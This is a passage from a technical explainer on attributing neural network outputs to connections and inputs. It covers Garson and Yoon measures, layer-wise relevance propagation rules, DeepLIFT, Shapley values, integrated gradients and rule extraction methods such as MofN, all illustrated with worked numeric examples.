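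ReLU units do allow another change. Zhao and colleagues describe multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate. For ReLU, this means dividing the outgoing weights by the same number. With a factor of 10, the contributions in our example become +18, +12 and −15, the net input becomes 10, and an outgoing weight of 1.5 becomes 0.15. The later unit still receives 1.5. The signs and the ratios between contributions to the same unit stay the same. However, comparing the raw size of contributions to two different ReLU units is unsafe because each unit may have its own scale.

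Even a ReLU unit can sometimes be flipped. For any z, the ReLU of z equals z plus the ReLU of −z, so flipping is possible if direct connections around the hidden layer can carry the extra z. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes another exception, which can arise when the second hidden layer has only one unit. Under certain conditions, the thresholds of units in the first hidden layer can then flip without changing the network's output.

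### Adding up the routes

An input normally reaches the output through many hidden units. In the 1990s, researchers proposed several measures that use only the weights to reduce all these routes to one number per input. Mak and Blanning present two of them together in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks* (1998), one by Garson and one by Yoon and colleagues.

Yoon and colleagues multiply the two weights along each route from an input to the output, w × v, and add up the signed products for each input. They then divide each input's sum by the total of the sums' absolute values over all inputs, which gives the input a share between −100% and +100%. Garson uses only the absolute values of the weights. For each hidden unit, he calculates an input's share of the total incoming weight and multiplies it by the outgoing weight. He then adds up these products for each input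 over the hidden units and divides by the total for all inputs, which gives a percentage that is never negative.

Consider a network with two inputs, A and B, and two hidden tanh units without biases. A has a weight of 2 to both hidden units. B has a weight of 1 to the first and −1 to the second. The hidden units' outgoing weights are also 1 and −1, respectively.

| Input | Products along the two routes | Yoon and colleagues | Garson |
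|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 and −2 | 0% | 67% |
| B | +1 and +1 | +100% | 33% |

The measures give very different results for A, and neither describes it well. When B is 1 and A is 0, the output is tanh(1) − tanh(−1) = 1.52. When A rises to 1, the output falls to tanh(3) − tanh(1) = 0.23. When B is −1, the same change in A raises the output from −1.52 to −0.23. So A matters a great deal because it weakens the effect of B, and whether it promotes or suppresses the output depends on B. In Yoon's signed sum, A's contributions cancel to zero. Garson's measure gives A 67%, which reflects its large weights but would be the same whatever their signs.

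Garson's measure has a further problem in ReLU networks. Suppose input A feeds only one hidden unit, input B feeds only another, and all the weights are 1. Garson's measure gives each input a 50% share. Multiplying A's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its hidden unit's outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it reduces A's share to 9%. Yoon's measure still gives each input 50%, because the signed products of the weights are still 1 and 1.

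Mak and Blanning objected that both measures ignore how steeply each hidden unit responds. A saturated sigmoid unit passes on very little of any change in its inputs. They therefore multiplied each route by the hidden unit's slope, s × (1 − s), averaged over the training cases. This doesn't prevent cancellation, since two routes with similar average slopes and opposite signs still add up to almost zero. Their second step, which reports each route separately, is more useful.

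Mak and Blanning tried this on a network with three hidden units, trained on the judgements of 36 business students about whether a company should launch a new product. One hidden unit promoted a launch if the company was dominant in its industry but financially weak. Another promoted it if the company was financially strong but not dominant. Financial strength therefore had a negative effect through one unit and a positive effect through the other. Garson's measure ranked it second of the seven inputs, while the two signed measures ranked the cost of developing the market second. A plausible reason is that the opposing effects of financial strength partly cancelled in the signed measures, although Mak and Blanning pointed to differences in how the measures are normalised. The company's market position also had effects in both directions, but all three measures ranked it first.

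All these measures leave out the input's activation, so they describe what happens when an input increases. A contribution is calculated for a particular set of inputs, and its sign can be the opposite of the weight's, as it is for our middle connection.

### What a label has to state

A full statement about that connection would be: "For this input, compared with a sender at 0, the connection raises the hidden unit's net input by 1.2, with the hidden unit oriented so that its weight to the first later unit is positive." A statement about its effect on the second later unit could be: "Through this hidden unit, the connection lowers the second later unit's net input by 1.92." The second statement doesn't have to specify an orientation, because removing the contribution has the same effect on the later unit whichever way the hidden unit is oriented. One can also leave out the orientation of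 a ReLU unit, unless one of the exceptions above applies.

If an input reaches the target by several routes, an explanation should report the positive and negative totals separately, since a net contribution of +0.1 could come from +0.1 alone or from +5.0 and −4.9. A label that covers many inputs should come with the share of them on which it holds. "Suppresses" should not be treated as "is evidence against" without further checks, since a negative weight may only cancel noise from another input.

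## How is a bounded output divided among the connections that produced it?

The contributions to a hidden unit add up exactly to its net input, but later units receive only its output. To see how much of that output depends on one connection, we can remove the connection and calculate the output again. For the tanh unit with contributions of +1.8, +1.2 and −1.5, a bias of −0.5 and an output of 0.762, this gives:

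| Connection removed | Net input without it | Output without it | Effect of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.8 | −0.8 | −0.664 | +1.426 |
| +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.197 | +0.959 |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.987 | −0.225 |

The −1.5 connection's contribution is larger in magnitude than the +1.2 connection's, but removing it changes the output less than a quarter as much because tanh saturates. Removing the suppressor moves the unit onto the flat part of the curve, while removing either promoter moves it down the steep middle.

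The three effects add up to 2.160, but the bias alone gives an output of tanh(−0.5) = −0.462, and the three connections together raise it by only 1.224. Removing inputs one at a time can also underestimate their effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0.

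The result also depends on how much one removes at a time. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey patches, and only the larger patches highlighted the main subject. Most other rules avoid the adding-up problem by fixing the total of the shares in advance.

### Proportional shares

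The most direct rule gives each connection the same fraction of the output as it has of the net input:

share = output × contribution / net input

In the example, the connections receive 1.371, 0.914 and −1.142, and the bias receives −0.381. The four shares add up to the output, 0.762. They also keep the proportions of the contributions, so the suppressor's share is again larger in magnitude than the +1.2 promoter's.

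Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this rule through a whole network. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. It starts with the score of one output unit, which becomes that unit's "relevance", and works back towards the inputs. A sending unit j collects relevance R from every unit k that it feeds:

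Rⱼ = sum over k of (contribution of j to k / net input of k) × Rₖ

This ensures conservation, meaning that in every layer, the relevance of the units and of the biases above them adds up to the same output score.

Oh applies the same rule forwards. At each unit, Oh calculates a "transformation rate", the output divided by the weighted sum, and multiplies every contribution by it before moving to the next layer. Oh extends the earlier example, where the contributions were 0.6, −1.2 and 4, by making the receiving unit the first of two hidden ReLU units. The second has a negative sum, so its output and rate are both 0 and it passes on no contributions. The first has a rate of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, so the inputs contribute 0.24, −0.48 and 1.6, which add up to the output of 1.36.

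Oh tested the method on a network that predicts house prices in the Boston area from 13 features, with an average error of about $2,330. For one set of features, the network predicted $29,060. In thousands of dollars, the number of rooms contributed +71.67, the ratio of pupils to teachers −24.98, and the percentage of residents of "lower status" −8.56. The 13 contributions add up to 29.06, but the largest is about two and a half times that, so a good deal of the explanation consists of large amounts that cancel.

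Oh compared these values with those from SHAP, a tool based on the Shapley values described below. SHAP gave the lower-status percentage +2.14 instead of −8.56 and also reversed the sign for the share of land in industrial use. The methods probably disagree because they start from different reference points. Oh scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so his contributions are relative to each feature's lowest value in the data, while SHAP starts from the average prediction, 23.18. A percentage of 7.53 could well lower the price relative to the lowest percentage in the data but raise it relative to a typical one. Oh warns that the values have different meanings, but he compared the methods on a single case, using their charts, and did not test which explanation better predicts what the network does.

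He also trained a second network to imitate a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the forest's, but the number of rooms now lowered the predicted price. Oh concluded that the forest and the original network work differently. They may, but his method explains the imitating network, which could produce predictions similar to the forest's in a different way.

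Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP, an older method, is equivalent to multiplying each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, with the slope of every activation function along the way replaced by the function's output divided by its net input. That ratio is Oh's transformation rate. His test network used leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so the ratio equals the ordinary slope. On such a network without biases (the published algorithm includes none), Oh's method therefore gives the same values as multiplying each input by the ordinary slope of the output.

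### When contributions nearly cancel

If the suppressor's contribution in the example were −2.9 and there were no bias, the net input would be 0.1. The proportional rule would then assign the senders 18, 12 and −29 times the unit's relevance.

The severity of this problem depends on the activation function. For a tanh unit the output is also about 0.1, so its shares of its own output are 1.79, 1.20 and −2.89, close to the original contributions. A sigmoid unit with the same net input has an output of 0.525, and its shares are 9.45, 6.30 and −15.22, although no sigmoid output can exceed 1. As the net input approaches 0, the ratio of output to net input approaches 1 for tanh but grows without limit for the sigmoid. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful results on networks with sigmoid units and suggested this ratio as the reason. Oh sets the rate to 0 when the sum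 is exactly 0, which prevents a division by zero, but the shares can still be huge when the sum is close to 0.

One remedy, the epsilon rule, adds a small number ε to the size of the net input before dividing. With ε = 0.1, the fractions fall from 18, 12 and −29 to 9, 6 and −14.5. They now add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. In the original example, where the net input is 1.0, the same ε removes only 9% of it. The rule therefore violates conservation mainly at units whose evidence is weak or contradictory.

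Other rules treat the two signs separately. The alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among the promoters and −β times the relevance among the suppressors, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. For +1.8, +1.2 and −2.9:

| Rule | +1.8 | +1.2 | −2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 18 | 12 | −29 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 9 | 6 | −14.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
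| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.16 | 0.77 | −0.94 |

The gamma rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing, which moves the net input away from 0. (The figures assume all sending activations are positive, as the rule requires.) As γ grows, the rule's results approach those of the alpha-beta rule with β = 0.

Samek and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 0 as a first choice for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network, because this setting needs no tuning and works well in practice. It is a poor choice for telling promoters from suppressors, because it gives every suppressor a share of 0. The promoters get 0.6 and 0.4 whether the suppressor is −1.5 or −2.9.

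Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, required the senders' shares of each unit to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so no share can grow without limit. Their method, contribution propagation, also works backwards. They applied it to image networks in which some units compare their inputs with a stored pattern and others pass on the largest of their inputs. For a comparing unit, a sender with activation x and stored value p receives a share proportional to exp(−β(x − p)²), where β (unrelated to the one above) sets how strict the comparison is. With two senders and β = 1, one that matches exactly gets 73% and one that misses by 1 gets 27%. For the other kind of unit, the largest input gets everything.

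Contributions are signed only at the final classifier, which adds up weighted features. Within the network, a sender whose mismatch lowered a unit's output still receives a smaller but positive share. The method can therefore show which pixels counted towards which class, but not which connections suppressed a hidden unit.

The method was still useful for finding faults. Landecker and colleagues trained a network to tell chairs from dalmatians, and it classified 94% of the test images correctly. In 5 of 60 test images, the background seemed to contribute more to the correct answer than the object did. They judged this by eye, so the count is rough.

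### Root points and deep Taylor decomposition

The rules for relevance propagation might look like a set of arbitrary fixes. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, derive several of them from a choice of reference. They consider a ReLU unit with a bias of 0 or less. While the unit is active, its output is a straight-line function of its inputs, so it can be divided exactly once we choose a "root point", a set of sending activations at which the output just reaches 0. Each connection then receives

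share = weight × (activation − activation at the root point)

This is the contribution against a reference from the previous section, with the reference chosen so that nothing is left over for the bias.

A ReLU unit with the same weights, activations and bias as our example has an output of 1.0. At the nearest root point, where the output is 0, the sending activations are 0.769, −0.702 and 0.697 instead of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.5. The shares are 0.262, 0.148 and 0.590, in proportion to the squares of the weights. The connection that contributes −1.5 gets the largest share. Its share is positive because its sender is less active than at the root point and so suppresses the unit less.

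If the senders are also ReLU units, their activations can't be negative, and Montavon and colleagues look for a root point by reducing only the promoters. With contributions of +1.8, +1.2 and −1.5 from such senders and the same bias, both promoters have to shrink by a third for the output to reach 0, so they receive 0.6 and 0.4, as under the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. The suppressor receives nothing because its contribution is unchanged at the root point.

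To continue into earlier layers, the theory approximates a hidden unit's relevance as its activation times a constant. This factor does depend on the activation, but Montavon and colleagues argue that it changes little because it is a sum over many other units. The theory also helps explain why the plain proportional rule gives noisy results in deep networks. According to Samek and colleagues, that rule's root point lies near the origin, far from any real input. They recommend the plain rule only for simple functions such as the top layers, and elsewhere the epsilon rule or a rule that favours promoters.

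### Measuring from a reference output

Shrikumar and colleagues let the user choose the reference. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on a reference input, records every unit's activation, and explains only the differences from those activations. The shares must add up to the change in the output, a property they call summation-to-delta. For a single activation function, the "rescale" rule is

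share = change in contribution × (change in output / change in net input)

If the three senders in our example have a reference of 0, the reference net input is the bias, −0.5, and the reference output is −0.462. The net input rises by 1.5 and the output by 1.224, so the ratio is 0.816. Multiplying each contribution by this ratio gives shares of 1.468, 0.979 and −1.224, which sum to 1.224. The bias gets no share because it is the same in both cases.

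This solves the problem of the two inputs that are both 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 when both inputs rise from 0 to 1, so each input receives 0.5, even though removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

The reference has to suit the question. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image, which matches the background of the digit images. For DNA sequences, they used the average frequencies of the four letters, or scrambled versions of each sequence.

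A bounded output can distort comparisons between inputs, whatever the reference. Suppose a sigmoid output unit receives the sum of two contributions. If the contributions are 50 and 0, the output is almost exactly 1 and the rescale rule assigns them 0.5 and 0. If they are 100 and 100, the output is still about 1 and the rule assigns 0.25 to each, so the first contribution's share halves even though the contribution has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the output unit's net input.

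For a softmax, they also subtract each sender's average contribution across all the classes from its contribution to each class. This removes the ambiguity in the earlier example, where a hidden unit contributed +1.14 to "cat" and −1.52 to "dog" with one set of weights, and +3.43 and +0.76 with an equivalent set. Both pairs become +1.33 and −1.33.

### Averaging over every order

The suppressor's effect depends on which other connections are present, because it lowers the output most where the curve is steep. If we start with the bias alone and add the connections one at a time, the suppressor lowers the output by 0.502 when added first, by 1.059 when added after only the +1.8 promoter, by 1.268 when added after only the +1.2 promoter, and by 0.225 when added last.

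Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average such effects over all possible orders. Three connections have six orders. The suppressor comes first in two of them and last in two, so its value is

(−0.502 × 2 − 1.059 − 1.268 − 0.225 × 2) / 6 = −0.630

The promoters get 1.108 and 0.746, and the total is again 1.224. Unlike the rescale rule, this division doesn't keep the proportions of the contributions, and the suppressor now counts for less than the +1.2 promoter.

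Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four conditions together, which *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) lists as linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. Linearity means that a connection's share for the sum of two functions is the sum of its shares for each. The dummy condition means that a connection that never interacts with the others gets exactly its own effect, or 0 if it has none. Symmetry means that connections with interchangeable effects get equal shares, and efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole change.

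Deng and colleagues illustrate how Shapley values differ from removal with a network that recognises a room as a study. Its score is 3 if there is a book, plus 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present, so a room with all three scores 5. Removing the book lowers the score by 5, and removing the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2, so the contributions measured by removal total 9. Shapley values divide the 2 points for having all three objects equally, giving the book 3.67 and the desk and lamp 0.67 each.

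They compared how 14 methods divide separate and joint effects, and proposed that a fair method should give each separate effect to its own input and divide each joint effect fully among the inputs involved. Shapley values, integrated gradients (described below) and DeepLIFT's rescale rule all meet this standard. Methods that meet it can still differ widely, since the rescale rule gives −1.224 and Shapley values give −0.630 for the same suppressor.

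The main drawback is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the connections. Three connections have 8 subsets, but a hidden unit with 60 inputs, like those in the sonar network, has more than 10¹⁸.

Shrikumar and colleagues' RevealCancel rule is a compromise that takes less computation than the full Shapley values. It groups the promoters and the suppressors separately, calculates a Shapley value for each group, and divides that value among the group's connections in proportion to their contributions. In our example the connections get 0.952, 0.635 and −0.363. The suppressor's share is smaller in magnitude than its full Shapley value, but all three shares are closer to the full Shapley values than the rescale rule's shares are.

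Treating the signs separately matters most when one input cancels another. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). For inputs of 5 and 3, the output is 3. The rescale rule assigns all of it to the second input and none to the first, though setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. RevealCancel, which treats the signs separately, assigns 1.5 to each input.

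A test on artificial DNA showed the same weakness. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise sequences that contained both of two patterns. The rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, and applying RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. Using RevealCancel in every layer added noise, so they kept the rescale rule for the convolutional layers, where weak signals that fail to activate a unit are often meaningless.

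### Gradients and paths

The gradient × input method uses the output's response to a tiny change in each input, rather than to the input's removal. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. The slope of tanh at a net input of 1.0 is 0.420, so the connections in our example get 0.756, 0.504 and −0.630. (The suppressor's value matches its Shapley value by coincidence.) Because these values depend on the slope at a single point, they need not add up to the output or to a change in it. If the unit were fully saturated, the slope and all the values would be close to 0.

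The slope can also jump, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a ReLU unit with one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, both contributions are 0. When it is just above 10, the output is barely positive, but the method assigns about +10 to the input and −10 to the bias. The rescale rule, with a reference of 0, assigns the input just the small output.

Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, averages the slope over a path. All the inputs move together in a straight line from the reference to their actual values, and the average slope for each input is multiplied by its total change:

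shareᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

F is the network's output, xᵢ the input and rᵢ its reference. The shares add up to the change in F. In our example, the net input moves from −0.5 to 1.0. The slope of tanh starts at 0.786, rises to 1 where the net input is 0, and falls to 0.420. Its average is 0.816, the same ratio as in the rescale rule, so the two methods give the same shares. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves this equivalence for a single layer. The methods can differ over several layers, because the product of the layers' average slopes does not generally equal the average slope of the whole. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially on simple networks.

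Integrated gradients divides the output among the network's inputs. *Conductance*, the measure proposed in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divides it among hidden units by counting only the part of each input's share that flows through the unit:

conductance of y = sum over i of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of (∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ) along the path

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the network's output. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = 2x and the output is y, capped at 1. When x is 1, y is 2 and the output has stopped rising, so activation × slope gives the hidden unit 0. Its conductance from a reference of 0 is 1, because the path includes the stretch where the output was still rising.

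The paper's tests used an image classifier with 5,484 filters, or channels. Removing high-conductance filters changed the predicted class after an average of 3.7 removals, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than 10. Across filters, the correlation with the effect of removal was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for activation alone and 0.92 for activation × slope. The paper's explanation for the last figure is that removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope, so the test favours activation × slope.

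Another test used each method to choose a few filters, then trained new classifiers on them. With five filters, the classifiers were right 69% of the time using conductance and 57% using activation × slope. With 20 filters, the results were closer, at 88% and 84%.

### Gates and recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Two common types, the LSTM and the GRU, control this state with gates. A gate is a sigmoid unit whose output, between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), multiplies another signal to control how much of it passes through. The rules for weighted sums don't cover how to divide this product between the gate and the signal.

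Samek and colleagues describe three ways to divide relevance between a gate and its signal. LRP-all gives all of it to the signal, LRP-half gives half to each, and LRP-prop divides it in proportion to their activations. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 0.3, LRP-prop gives 75% to the gate and 25% to the signal. If the signal is −0.8 instead, the activations add up to only 0.1, and the shares become 900% and −800%. The same problem occurs in sums whose terms nearly cancel.

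LRP-all treats a gate as a connection weight that varies. In deep Taylor decomposition, this corresponds to a root point that keeps the gate's value and sets the signal's net input to 0. In comparisons by Arras and colleagues, LRP-all clearly did better than the other two rules on standard LSTMs, though the others can have an advantage on modified ones. For a tanh on its own, these LRP methods pass the relevance through unchanged and divide it among the contributions to the net input. The tanh adds little error while it stays on the nearly straight part of its curve.

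Samek and colleagues applied LRP-all and the epsilon rule to a network that answers questions about pictures. For counting questions, the words most often ranked as relevant were "what", "how" and "many". With gradient × input, the top words were "things", "objects" and "the". The LRP words look more sensible to a reader, but that is not direct evidence that the network relied on them.

DeepLIFT's contributions can fail to add up to the change in output when a network multiplies values, as Ancona and colleagues show with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). When x₁ rises from a reference of 0 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. The rescale rule, with ordinary derivatives for the multiplication, assigns 1 to each input, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients assigns 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, which add up to the correct total of 1.

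A different approach follows the hidden state through time. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, write each new state as a fraction of the old one plus new evidence:

hₜ = αₜ × hₜ₋₁ + evidenceₜ

A word's contribution to a class is its evidence multiplied by all the later fractions α and by the weight from the final state to the class. Suppose a state with a single number takes in evidence of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.18 from three words, keeping half of the old state at the second word and 80% at the third. The contributions to the final state are 0.24, −0.32 and 0.18, which add up to 0.10. Subtracting successive states would give 0.6, −0.7 and 0.2, which also add up to 0.10 but don't account for how much the later steps shrink each word's evidence.

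The formula fits a GRU exactly, with its update gate as α. In an LSTM, the memory passes through a tanh before it reaches the hidden state, and Du and colleagues in effect treat that tanh as a straight line. That approximation is accurate for a memory value of 0.2, whose tanh is 0.197, but not for a value of 2, whose tanh is 0.964.

Even in a GRU, the sum does not fully separate the contributions of different words, because the evidence at each step depends on the earlier state as well as on the new word. In "not dislike", part of the effect of "not" is credited to "dislike". Du and colleagues therefore also calculate contributions for whole phrases.

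### When the rules agree

For our tanh unit, the main rules give the following shares:

| Rule | +1.8 | +1.2 | −1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, one at a time | 1.426 | 0.959 | −0.225 | 2.160 |
| Proportional | 1.371 | 0.914 | −1.142 | 1.142 (0.762 with the bias) |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.457 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.762 |
| Rescale and integrated gradients | 1.468 | 0.979 | −1.224 | 1.224 |
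| RevealCancel | 0.952 | 0.635 | −0.363 | 1.224 |
| Shapley values | 1.108 | 0.746 | −0.630 | 1.224 |
| Gradient × input | 0.756 | 0.504 | −0.630 | 0.630 |

All the methods rank the +1.8 connection first, and none turns a promoter into a suppressor or the reverse. They differ in how they rank the suppressor against the +1.2 promoter. The rules that keep the proportions of the contributions rank the suppressor higher, while removal, RevealCancel and Shapley values rank the promoter higher.

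If the unit had no activation function, every rule in the table except alpha-beta would return the original contributions. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP without extra rules gives the same result as gradient × input in a network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. They also prove that this form of LRP matches DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 if the network has no biases and its activation functions output 0 for an input of 0, as ReLU and tanh do.

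In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients from a reference of 0 gives the same contributions as the other three methods. Doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles its output, so the slopes stay the same along the whole path from the reference to the input. Although the four methods are derived differently, their agreement does not independently confirm an explanation, because in such a network they always produce identical numbers.

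It does not extend to Shapley values either. For a ReLU unit with contributions of +1.8, +1.2 and −1.5 and no bias, those four methods return these same contributions, while the Shapley values are 1.45, 1.00 and −0.95. The ReLU leaves the full net input of 1.5 unchanged, but Shapley values average over every order in which the connections can be added, and in some orders the net input becomes negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, so adding the negative connection lowers the output by less than 1.5.

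## How is a pattern of contributions turned into a stated explanation?

Suppose two sigmoid units each have two incoming connections, and every connection contributes +2 when its sender is on and 0 when it is off. The units differ only in their biases:

| Senders on | Output with a bias of −3 | Output with a bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.269 |
| One | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0.731 | 0.953 |

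If we count a unit as on when its output exceeds 0.5, the first unit computes AND, because it needs both senders, and the second computes OR, because one sender is enough. Yet both units receive the same contributions, +2 and +2, when both senders are on. To state a unit's rule, we also need to know which combinations of contributions are large enough to overcome its bias.

In the early 1990s, several researchers developed rule extraction methods, which find these combinations and write them as rules. Another approach from the same period lists the reasons for one decision at a time.

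### Searching for sufficient combinations

Fu (1995), in *Translation of a neural network into a rule-based expert system*, a patent he filed in 1991, treats each unit's output as a "concept" and its inputs as attributes. An attribute is positive if its connection has a positive weight and negative if the weight is negative. Activations in his networks lie between 0 and 1, so the sign of a contribution always matches the sign of the weight. The method has four steps:

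1. Find every combination of up to k positive attributes that turns the unit on when all the negative attributes are absent.
2. For each combination, find which negative attributes have to be absent, assuming that all the others are present.
3. Swap the roles of the positive and negative attributes to find the combinations that turn the unit off.
4. Rewrite the rules about hidden units in terms of the network's inputs.

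In Fu's example, the positive attributes P1, P2 and P3 have weights of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.03, and the negative attributes N1, N2 and N3 have weights of −0.05, −0.01 and −0.01. The unit has no bias, its sigmoid is 20 times as steep as the standard one, and the concept counts as confirmed if the output exceeds 0.9. P1 and P2 together produce an output of 0.94 if no negative attribute is present, but only 0.80 if all three are. If N1 is absent, the output is at least 0.92 whatever the values of N2 and N3. This gives the rule "if P1 and P2 and not N1, then the concept holds". Testing the other combinations in the same way gives four more rules, such as "if P1, P2 and P3 and not N2", so even a unit with six inputs needs five rules.

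The rules depend on how strong an output has to be to count as "yes". For output units, Fu gives the example of counting outputs above 0.9 as "yes" and below 0.1 as "no". For hidden units, the example cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. With a "yes" cut-off of 0.6, the OR unit in our opening example is on when one sender is on, since its output is 0.731. With a cut-off of 0.9, it is on only when both senders are on, so the method would describe the same unit as AND. The AND unit's output never exceeds 0.731, so with a cut-off of 0.9 it would have no confirming rule.

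The search can be very long, because a hidden unit with 127 inputs has more than 254 million combinations of five. Fu shortens it by skipping combinations whose result is already certain. For example, if P1 alone confirms the concept, then P1 and P2 together must confirm it too. He also skips any combination that can't reach the cut-off even with its strongest possible additions. Before extracting rules, he simplifies the network by setting small weights to zero, merging hidden units with similar incoming weights and training again, so the rules describe the simplified network, not the original one.

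Fu tested the method on a public set of 8,124 mushrooms, each labelled edible or poisonous and described by 22 features. The network had 127 inputs, 63 hidden units and two outputs. The method extracted 233 rules, which correctly classified all 1,000 training mushrooms and 99.6% of another 1,000, more than the network did. Only 67 of the rules applied to any training mushroom. The other 166 describe combinations of features that did not occur in the training data, so that data can't confirm them, though they may reveal how the network would generalise.

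Fidelity is how often the rules and the network give the same answer, which is different from accuracy. Fu considers their performance equivalent if they agree on at least 95% of a random sample of possible inputs. In another test, on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors, he reports that a small set of rules agreed with the network nearly 100% of the time.

### At least M of these N

Lists of sufficient combinations are often repetitive. A unit that turns on when any three of four conditions hold needs four rules, and a unit that turns on when any five of ten hold needs 252. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed this repetition when they used SUBSET, their name for a search like Fu's. Their alternative, MofN, searches directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". If M equals N, the rule is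 AND, and if M is 1, it is OR.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a unit that has seven incoming connections. Three have weights of about 6.1 and four have weights of about 1.1. The threshold is 10.9, which is a bias of −10.9 in our notation. The method has six steps:

1. Group connections with similar weights, here into a strong group of three and a weak group of four.
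2. Replace each weight with the average for its group.
3. Remove any group that never affects whether the unit is on. The four weak connections contribute at most 4.4 together, and adding one strong connection gives 10.5, which is still below the threshold. Two strong connections contribute 12.2 and need no help. The weak group therefore makes no difference.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the biases.
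5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold, here "6.1 × the number of strong senders that are on > 10.9".
6. Remove the numbers where possible, which gives "at least 2 of A, C and F".

Towell and Shavlik give senders such as A, C and F a meaning by building their networks from rules written by people. Each hidden unit starts as a named part of a rule, and extra connections with small weights allow training to correct the rule. They assume that training does not change what the unit stands for. They found that the meanings were usually stable, but acknowledge the assumption may not hold in general. The method doesn't work on networks that start from random weights.

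They tested it on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, using 106 sequences of 57 letters. The second was to find splice junctions, the borders between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it removes when making a protein, using 1,000 sequences of 60 letters. The original rules correctly classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. On unseen examples, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the trained networks in both tests, while the SUBSET rules were significantly less accurate.

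Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, on the training examples:

| Agreement with the network | SUBSET | MofN |
|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, overall | 86% | 93% |
| When the network was right | 87% | 95% |
| When the network was wrong | 38% | 31% |
| Promoters, overall | 87% | 99% |
| When the network was right | 90% | 98% |
| When the network was wrong | 24% | 10% |

The overall 99% agreement for promoters can't be higher than the agreement in both kinds of case, so at least one of those figures must be slightly off. Despite the high overall agreement, the rules rarely reproduce the network's mistakes, so they would be little help to someone who wanted to know why the network had misclassified a particular promoter.

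Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules can be more accurate than the network because extraction removes small weights that fit accidents of the training data. When they changed the training to reduce this overfitting, the network improved and the rules lost their earlier advantage. A set of rules can therefore outperform a network by leaving out part of what the network does. This is useful if the goal is better rules about DNA, but higher accuracy is a warning sign if the goal is to explain the network.

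SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, even with a limit on the number per unit. For a promoter network with about 3,000 connections, MofN produced nine rules. Five were still weighted sums, such as 3.0 times the number of matches to one DNA pattern plus 1.8 times the number of matches to another, with a threshold of 10. The nine rules are far more compact than the network, but applying the weighted sums still takes some arithmetic. SUBSET's search time grows exponentially with the number of connections to a unit, while MofN's grows roughly with the cube of that number.

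The extracted rules gave some information about biology. They omitted the original rules about how the DNA helix twists, which the network had learned not to use. EITHER, a program that edits rules without a neural network, also dropped those rules, so the omission probably reflects the data rather than the extraction method.

### Fitting the weights to a template

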